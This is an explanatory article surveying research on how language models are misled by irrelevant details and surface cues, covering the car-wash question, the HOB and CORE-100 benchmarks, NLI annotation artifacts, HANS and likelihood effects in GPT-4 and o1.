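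They then selected three additions that could follow any problem: a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The cat sentence alone more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Taken together, the three additions raised R1's error rate from about 1.5% to 4.5%. Many replies also became much longer, which makes them slower and more expensive even when the answer is right.

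Strictly speaking, the suggestion of 175 is a misleading hint rather than an irrelevant addition. A model might reasonably give some weight to a user's guess, but it has no similar reason to give weight to the cat sentence.

When a model makes few errors to begin with, a small loss of accuracy is a large relative increase in errors, so "more than doubled" and "2 points" can describe similar results. In Sun and colleagues' test, o3's error rate rose from 2.6% to 4.3% after one added sentence, an increase of 1.7 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds.

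### When longer reasoning makes it worse

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice that a detail is irrelevant, but also more chances to use it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. "Test-time compute" is the computing a model does while answering.

Some of the tasks were counting questions with irrelevant details. In a typical one, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and you have to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is two. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details as their reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o-series models were less distracted, but tended to answer incorrectly when a question was framed like a well-known problem. As with nonsense questions, the effect of reasoning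 varied by developer.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. At first they relied on hours of study, but with longer reasoning they gave more weight to less informative facts, such as sleep or stress. Giving the models solved examples largely corrected this.

The researchers chose these tasks because they expected longer reasoning to hurt performance, so the results don't mean that it usually does. But they do show that extra reasoning doesn't reliably prevent distraction, since a model that keeps returning to the 61% may eventually use it in its answer.

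### Typing errors in patients' messages

Irrelevant details are common outside mathematics too, and they need not be whole sentences. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT changed the style of patients' messages while keeping the medical facts. They added typing errors and extra spaces, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and changed or removed signs of the patient's gender. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or have further tests.

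The changes made the models 7% to 9% more likely to recommend managing the problem at home. Colorful language, such as slang and dramatic expressions, had the largest effect. The models also made more errors about female patients, including wrongly advising them to stay at home.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. The objection raised against NoOp also applies to some of these changes, since a doctor might learn something from a patient's hesitant or alarmed tone. Extra spaces and typing errors are harder to defend as medical evidence. In the training text, they may correlate with the writer's education or the seriousness of the discussion, for example, and a model could have learned those associations without anyone intending it.

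## Why did models say to walk to the car wash?

The best-known example of a number that belongs in the question but still misleads models is the distance to a car wash.

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant) about wanting to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The exchange spread widely. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that it drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News alone.

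Jo also sorted the wrong replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to a version with the car wash 100 meters away. About 70% treated the question as one about distance and pointed out that the walk takes a minute or two. About 20% added that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. These would be good reasons to walk if the car weren't needed at the destination. The remaining 10% mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

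### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, tested 53 of them and published the results four days after the Mastodon post, too soon for the models to have learned the answer from the discussion. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also promotes Opper's products, but the company has released the data from every run.

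Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. When asked once, 11 models chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three never did, and 15 gave mixed answers, including GPT-5, which was right seven times. The share of correct answers was nearly the same in the single run (21%) and the ten repeats (20%). Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with repetition, but only because the standard became stricter.

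A correct choice didn't always come from correct reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in the single run on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models scored higher and 46 scored lower (the article gives 48, which doesn't match its own scores).

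The poll is a rough measure of what people can do. Rapidata places short questions in mobile apps, where users can answer one instead of watching an advertisement. They earn nothing extra for a correct answer, and someone who taps a button without reading has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose that everyone who read the question chose "drive" and everyone else tapped at random. If *a* is the share who read it, then *a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = 0.715, so *a* is 43%. The poll can't distinguish this case from one in which nearly everyone read the question and more than a quarter of them made the models' mistake.

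The question is also somewhat ambiguous. It doesn't say where the car is, and people usually ask whether to walk or drive only when either would work. Someone who takes the question as sincere might infer that the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash. Wunderlich presents this advice as absurd, but it makes sense if the car is already there. Still, ambiguity can't explain most of the models' wrong answers, because the reasons they gave were about the short distance, not about where the car was.

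### Moving the car wash

If distance drives the answer, changing the distance should change it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. They did not let the models write a reply. They added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

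A positive score means the model favors walking, and a negative score means it favors driving. The score is a difference of logarithms, so a score of 2.3 means "walk" is about ten times as probable as "drive", and a score of 4.6 means it is about a hundred times as probable.

With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. These scores mean "walk" was between nine and about a million times as probable as "drive". The seventh model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving, with a score of −2.4.

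Li and colleagues then tried 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked about a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far. A model that bases its decision on the need for the car should favor driving to the car wash at any distance, so its scores should form a flat line below zero.

Every model's scores for the car wash fell with distance, along much the same curve as its scores for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. The table gives three examples.

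| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it favors driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The need for the car shifted Qwen3-4B's scores the most, but the model favored walking short distances so strongly that it still got the answer wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's scores shifted much less, but it got the answer right because it hardly favored walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

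Someone who knows that the car has to come along may still be surer about driving 100 kilometers than 10 meters, since nobody would walk 100 kilometers anyway, so a sloping curve is not in itself a mistake. The clear error is a score above zero at short distances, which six of the models had. For GPT-OSS-120B, the weak preference for walking to the coffee shop is better evidence than the slope. Its success also depended on the format. In Opper's test, where it had to give reasons, it chose "drive" only once in ten tries.

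The same pattern appeared with a gas station and a tire shop. It also appeared when the tempting feature was the low price of a business that couldn't provide the service, or the short distance someone had to carry a heavy purchase. But in the price and carrying cases, the shift was large enough for most of the models to choose correctly at every price or distance. So a model can respond to an unstated requirement in the same gradual way and still answer correctly, as long as the requirement affects its choice more than the surface feature does.

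### Which requirements do models miss?

To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Its main 142 questions each combine a tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement of one of five kinds:

- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the chosen means has to be able to do the job. Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot.
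- Validity: a precondition has to hold. A car with a flat tire is no use for driving.
- Scope: the business has to offer the service. A gas station may not repair tires.
- Procedure: a step or time limit matters, such as closing time.

Fourteen models answered 84.2% of these questions correctly on average. They averaged 61.5% on presence questions, the kind that includes the car wash, and between 82% and 93% on each of the other kinds. The car wash question is therefore unusually hard, and models handle most unstated requirements correctly. Scores on presence questions varied widely, from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 61% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

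HOB has versions of 19 scenarios in which the tempting feature is strong, medium or weak. In one scenario, the car wash is 50 meters, a 10-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the feature weakened. Part of that rise doesn't reflect better reasoning, because a distance of two miles itself suggests driving.

### Right for the wrong reason

A model may answer "drive" because it accounts for the fact that the car must be at the car wash, or it may just default to driving as the safe answer. Asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two. That errand doesn't require the car, so only a model that accounts for where the car must be will switch to "walk".

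HOB includes versions without the requirement, but they differ from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes could affect the answer. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a stricter test of 100 pairs in which the two versions differ by a minimal edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the answer because a couch is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on each answer and the edit reversed their preference.

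The scoring uses two probabilities. *p*A is how often the model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the requirement applies. *p*R is how often it chooses that option after the edit has removed the requirement. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always gives the cautious answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get 100% on a test of only questions where the requirement applies.

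Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of cases where it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. DeepSeek R1 chose correctly in 96% of cases where the requirement applied and chose the cautious option in 12% of cases where it didn't, so its selectivity is slightly higher, at 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84. An ordinary test would rank Claude Opus 4.6 above DeepSeek R1. The table shows all ten models, and its last column covers the presence questions alone.

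| | *p*A | *p*R | *S* | *p*A on presence questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
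| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | |

A little algebra shows how much an ordinary test flatters a model. Its accuracy over both versions of the questions is the average of *p*A and 1 − *p*R. Subtracting that average from *p*A leaves half the difference between two error rates:

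½ × (*p*R − (1 − *p*A))

The ordinary score is too high when a model applies nonexistent requirements more often than it misses real ones, and all ten models did this. GPT-5.4 applied nonexistent requirements in 30.6% of cases and missed real ones in 8.4%, so its ordinary score was 11 points too high.

A model that is unsure whether a requirement applies could sensibly choose the option that works either way. Driving unnecessarily wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip. That reasoning hardly justifies the models' choices in these pairs, however, because the raters agreed that the other option was better.

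Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and its lead means little because its 95% confidence interval, 0.82 to 0.92, includes the raters' score of 0.867. The intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include that score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure is optimistic, because they used the same ratings to select the questions and dropped those on which people disagreed.

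HOB's own car-wash question seems to have failed the human checks, since its label appears in a list of 15 scenarios that failed them even after a rewrite. The list doesn't give the reason, which may have been awkward wording rather than disagreement about the answer.

Li and colleagues conclude that leading models have not solved the car-wash problem. The last column of the table supports this for GPT-5.4, which chose the cautious option on fewer than half of the presence questions. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of those questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 answered nearly all of them correctly. The main error of these four models was to answer as if there were requirements that didn't exist.

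Stating the requirement helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout scored 16 points higher when the question said that the couch was far too heavy to carry than when it described the couch's gray fabric cover. Adding such irrelevant details changed accuracy by no more than about two points.

### Making the model state the goal first

Jo tried to find out what kind of instruction would fix the original question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered it 20 times under each of six conditions:

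| Added instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| "Expert advisor" role | 0% |
| Role, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 30% |
| Role, plus four reasoning steps | 85% |
| Role, reasoning steps and facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

The four steps come from STAR (situation, task, action, result), a method for answering job-interview questions. They contain no information about cars, but they helped far more than telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway.

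The "task" step seems to matter most. When the prompt included only the role and steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, but in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get there, "drive" is the natural continuation.

A few weeks later, in a follow-up titled *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo found that the same steps could fail inside a longer set of instructions. With the short instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials of a final check. Jo then used the instructions from a real product for practicing job interviews, which contained the same four steps among more than 60 lines. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car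 wash.

Jo attributes the wrong answers to the model answering before it worked through the steps. The long instructions included "lead with specifics", which encouraged that order. In an informal test, one reply began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long instructions also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and Jo did not test them without the answer-first advice. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from the four steps.

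### Do the fixes survive a paired test?

Jo's experiments use only one question, and the answer is always "drive", so an instruction that made the model recommend driving everywhere would look like a complete success. Paired scoring detects this because the change in selectivity is the change in *p*A minus the change in *p*R. If an instruction makes a model more cautious in general, both probabilities rise and the gain cancels out.

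Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

Listing the necessary conditions can improve overall scores without fixing the original error. On HOB, it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, it left *p*A almost unchanged and raised *p*R by about 0.05, so selectivity fell. Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on questions where the requirement applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the whole improvement came from other prompts.

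A fourth instruction did the most harm. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. This raised DeepSeek R1's *p*R by 0.31 and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its *p*A barely changed, so a test without the edited versions would have missed the harm.

Such instructions may still be useful, because the test's format may explain why GPT-5.4 didn't improve. CORE-100 requires the first line of the reply to give the answer, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand must choose before it lists any conditions. Jo's interview product had the same problem. DeepSeek R1, the one model that reliably improved, reasons before it replies. Li and colleagues instead attribute GPT-5.4's lack of improvement to its *p*A already being near the maximum, but on presence questions it was only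 0.47.

Automatic grading can also distort a paired test. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 replies. When they told it about the unstated requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong, because it applied the requirement where it no longer held. When they showed it only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no errors.

### Impossible tasks full of numbers

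The car-wash question has a correct option. But in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested tasks that nobody can carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters underwater. The model should push back on these tasks instead of giving a plan. The researchers added an average of six numbers to each task, such as prices, times and distances, so that it looked like an ordinary planning problem.

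The SaliTrap paper calls the fault "salience bias", in which prominent but irrelevant details lead a model to calculate and overlook a basic condition of the task. The SaliTrap test has 1,145 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 14.4% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8.8%.

These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting questions until a strong model, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, failed them. They also graded strictly, failing replies that pointed out the problem but still provided the plan. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases.

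Models did worse on questions with more numbers, which fits the idea that numbers prompt them to calculate. However, the researchers compared different questions, so something else about the ones with more numbers may have made them harder.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They took replies in which four models mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the impossible fact on its own, without the planning task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. But all of the original replies had mentioned the problem, so the result doesn't show whether the models had the knowledge in cases where they never mentioned it.

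The study also found that a short instruction to check whether the task is possible raised success rates substantially in both models tested. But every SaliTrap task is impossible, so the instruction may just have made the models more likely to reject any request.

### Newer models and a famous question

*The Carwash Test, Part II*, by Christopher Horrocks (May 2026), reported 51 new runs of a similar question in consumer chat apps. Thirty of the answers were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 answered correctly when it could decide how much to reason. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes.

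With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so Horrocks suspects that the app produced all four replies in the same way. They should probably count as one failure. With reasoning mode on, all but GPT-5.4 answered correctly. Reasoning seems to help more here than it did with nonsense questions, but not reliably. In Opper's test, Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice in ten tries.

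Horrocks ran most configurations only once, so small changes over time may be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, which Horrocks attributes to an update. But a model that is right half the time would fail and then pass in one out of four such comparisons, even without an update.

A correct answer to the original question has also become harder to interpret, because a model trained after February 2026 may well have seen the answer many times. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and models have learned it. That is too sweeping, given the failures in May.

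The gift-card version offers some protection against memorized answers, because a model that has only memorized "drive" will give that answer there too. New situations of the same kind also help. One CORE-100 question, which Li and colleagues put to ten models in July, asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. On average, the models chose "drive" 46% of the time. None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026.

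## Do surface features cause the wrong answers?

When Li and colleagues moved the car wash further away, the models' preference for walking weakened, so distance clearly influenced the answer. For many other errors, the evidence linking them to a surface feature is less direct. Sometimes researchers only observe that the feature and the errors occur together. The evidence is stronger when models are tested on questions where relying on the feature leads to a particular wrong answer, and they give that answer. The strongest evidence comes from changing the training data and seeing errors appear or disappear, because this also shows where the models learned to rely on the feature.

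### Clues left by crowd workers

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Gupta and colleagues used in their word-salad tests. To collect examples, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers developed habits, such as using negation to write the false sentence. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

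In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal about the label by training a simple program to choose it from the second sentence alone. The program was right for 67% of the examples in one dataset, SNLI, and about 53% in another, MNLI, while always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were more common in second sentences labelled as contradictions. So was "cat", probably because many of the original sentences described photographs of dogs.

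Gururangan and colleagues call such clues annotation artifacts. To test whether better models relied on them, the researchers split the examples into those the simple program got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models, which were given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the program got right and 72.7% on the others. The gap is consistent with the model using the clues but doesn't prove that it did. The examples that the program got wrong may also be harder to reason about, and 72.7% is still about twice the accuracy of guessing. Some of the clues are also legitimate. A dog is an animal, so the word "animal" naturally appears in many sentences that follow from one about a dog.

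*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that datasets written by language models contain such clues, as those written by crowd workers do.

### Sentences built to mislead

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models decide that one sentence follows from another because the two share words. In MNLI's training examples, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. The researchers counted 2,158 examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so a model could do well by checking for shared words.

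Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, every word of "The actor paid the judge" appears in "The actor was paid by the judge", but the first does not follow from the second.

BERT, the strongest of the four models tested, scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the rule misleads, the models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where two nouns were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

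A score near zero is more informative than one of 50%, because a model that guessed when the sentences were hard would be right about half the time. Crowd workers averaged 76%, so people found some of the pairs hard too. But they did about equally well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%), which suggests that shared words didn't cause their mistakes.

Models trained on this kind of data still have the habit. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models judged the second sentence to follow from the first in 94.7% of HANS pairs.

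### Do newer models still use the clues?

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.7. They removed every noun from the sentences, which often leaves people unable to answer, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

*R* = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

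If chance is 33% and a model's score falls from 89% to 72%, the model keeps about 70% of its advantage.

The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. ANLI's writers had to fool strong models, so they left fewer clues. Grok 4.7, which always reasons, kept similar shares on both datasets (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI).

The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely distributed. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. These two models wrote some pairs in MNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid its best-known clues. The table shows the range of *R* across the tested models.

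| Words removed | New pairs in MNLI's style | New pairs without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Without nouns, every model kept more of its advantage on the MNLI-style pairs. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes clues such as "not" and "never", made the MNLI-style pairs harder than the others for all seven models tested this way. Memorisation can't explain this result, because the pairs were new.

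When the sentences were intact, however, every model scored at least 93% on the pairs without clues, only 1 to 5 points below its score on the MNLI-style pairs. The models could evidently draw the inferences without the clues, and relied on them heavily only after the researchers had destroyed most of the meaning. This is much less serious than BERT's failure on intact sentences, because using the remaining clues is a reasonable way to guess at a damaged sentence. Such guessing may also partly explain why older classifiers kept their answers when researchers scrambled the words.

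The comparison is not perfectly clean. The pairs without clues had longer second sentences, and a single volunteer checked most of the new pairs.

### Changing the training data

McCoy and colleagues also tried to remove the habit that HANS had exposed by retraining the four models on MNLI's 392,702 training examples plus 30,000 pairs like those in HANS. Most of the errors disappeared. Most of the same networks could learn to avoid the habit, so the original training data was a major cause of it.

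But the models sometimes learned a new surface rule instead. In one version, the added pairs with a passive first sentence, like the one about the actor and the judge, were all pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. BERT then got every passive pair wrong where the second sentence does follow. It had probably learned to treat a passive first sentence as a sign that the second doesn't follow.

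In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did the opposite and deliberately taught language models a habit, using grammar as the surface feature. They chose 17 kinds of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work, and gave each kind its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France" follows the pattern for countries.

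They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such examples. The model then had to supply the last word or phrase of sentences in five wordings. Each wording used either the fact's own pattern or the pattern of another kind of fact. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions.

| Wording | Example for the country pattern | Own pattern (1B / 7B / 13B) | Another kind's pattern (1B / 7B / 13B) |
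|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.42 / 0.51 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.40 / 0.43 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.41 / 0.49 / 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.24 / 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.24 |
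| Paraphrase, new grammar | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.53 / 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.63 / 0.50 |

In the first three rows, switching to a sentence pattern used for another kind of fact lowered accuracy by roughly 0.4 to 0.5, even though the models had already answered correctly about the same facts. Some of the wrong answers fit the new pattern. For example, when a sentence about Catalonia used the pattern for saying what type of thing something is, the 7B model answered "province" instead of "Spain".

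Replacing key words with antonyms made almost no difference as long as the grammar stayed the same. Changing the grammar while keeping the meaning did more damage, at least in the smallest model, whose accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.53. The largest model's accuracy fell by only 0.10.

The paper's much-quoted example is "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammar as "Where is Paris located?" and still drew the answer "France". This example looks unrepresentative, because the right grammar did not help the models recover the answer from random words. Accuracy was only 0.13 to 0.24 when random words followed the right pattern, slightly lower than when they followed the wrong one. A simpler explanation for "France" is that the question contains the word "Paris".

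The other rows also have weaknesses. Lacking "a superficial detachment" from something means, if anything, being connected to it, so that antonym version hardly reverses the meaning. The researchers also kept the wording neutral to avoid phrases like "is located in" that reveal the kind of fact, so the meaning of a sentence doesn't indicate whether a country, a genre or something else fits. The sentence about Catalonia ended with "with its corresponding", and "province" follows that more naturally than "Spain" does.

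The experiment is good evidence that training can make a model associate answers with a grammatical pattern, but weaker evidence that the model would follow the pattern when the input's meaning clearly calls for a different answer. A model would have to do that to count as relying on surface features.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned, on tasks such as rating the mood of tweets. When they reworded the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 with patterns they classed as belonging to the task and 0.36 with the others. However, they had classed the patterns by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, and an instruction that failed once is likely to fail again when closely reworded, whatever the cause. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what data those models were trained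 on. They did not test reasoning models.

The training experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* has a cleaner design because it varied only the strength of a planted link between surnames and facts. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six facts such as a university and an employer. A person's surname determined the linked fact with probability ρ, and otherwise the fact was random. The researchers trained small models on half of these people and taught the models to answer "I don't know" about people outside the training data.

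As the surface association in the training data grew stronger (higher ρ), the models recalled fewer facts about people in that data and more often answered questions about people who were not in it. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant than models with 100 million. The models were small and the data artificial, but the results show directly that strengthening a surface association in training can produce more errors.

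### When the right answer is unlikely text

A model can also go wrong because the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They asked GPT-4 to reverse sequences of words. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely answers and 13% for unlikely ones.

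GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It could decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the cipher shifted each letter by 13 places, the usual choice in online text. When the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder.

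The likelihood of the answer is also a surface feature. It connects the cipher errors to the memorised puzzle answers, since the published solution to a famous riddle is very likely text. Some of the advantage of likely answers is legitimate, because a person who has decoded most of an ordinary sentence can guess the rest, but can't do so with a random string of words.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens to reach unlikely answers.

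The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, o1 scored 100% when it made acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it used the second. A gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Reasoning training had reduced the influence of probability but not removed it. These results are from 2024, so they don't show how strong the influence is in current models.

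### Other possible causes

These errors could have sources other than the training text. Song and colleagues trace biases in models' reasoning to the training text, the design of the network, and later training on human preferences. The wrong answers could also result from tokenisation, a tendency to comply with requests, or a lack of skill, rather than from surface features.

Models work on tokens, not individual letters, so if tokenisation caused the errors, they should be concentrated in tasks that depend on letters, spelling or spacing. The cipher errors fit this prediction, as does GPT-4's trouble with counting letters. The other errors mostly don't. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" consist of the same words, and the altered riddle about the cowboy only replaces one weekday with another. Reversing a sequence of words doesn't require knowing their letters,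 but GPT-4's accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was.

A tendency to comply is a more plausible cause of wrong answers to nonsense questions. Developers train chat models to be helpful, which could teach them to answer when they should object. If so, models should do better when the prompt invites objections, and an instruction to acknowledge uncertainty did reduce errors about invented medical details. Models from different developers should also behave differently, and in Arena's results, how often models clearly pushed back on nonsense questions varied widely between developers.

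Eagerness to help can't explain a wrong answer when the right one would be just as cooperative. For example, telling someone to drive to the car wash is as cooperative as telling them to walk. Training in helpfulness also can't explain the errors of BERT, which only chose labels, or of the original GPT-3, which answered nonsense questions without any training in conversation.

If lack of skill alone caused the errors, they would occur with or without a misleading feature, and removing the feature would not help. Skill clearly explains them partly, since irrelevant numbers harm small models far more than large ones. But models did worse on the altered riddles, even though these are easier than the originals, and they improved when Malek and colleagues removed the familiar wording from altered puzzles. The models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' study also handled intact sentences well without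 the usual clues.

Surface features therefore explain the errors on altered problems better than the rival explanations do, and they also explain why so many of the wrong answers are correct for the original problems. The cause is less clear for nonsense questions. A nonsense question usually looks like a sensible one, which makes a model more likely to answer it, but so does training the model to be helpful. The tests with chat models don't separate these two effects.

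### Looking inside the network

Another test for lack of skill is whether a model has the necessary information when it answers incorrectly. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, includes questions like the car wash one, on which models averaged 40%. The paper's explanation is that models have the information that a car must be present to be washed but fail to use it. This is plausible, but wrong answers alone can't confirm it.

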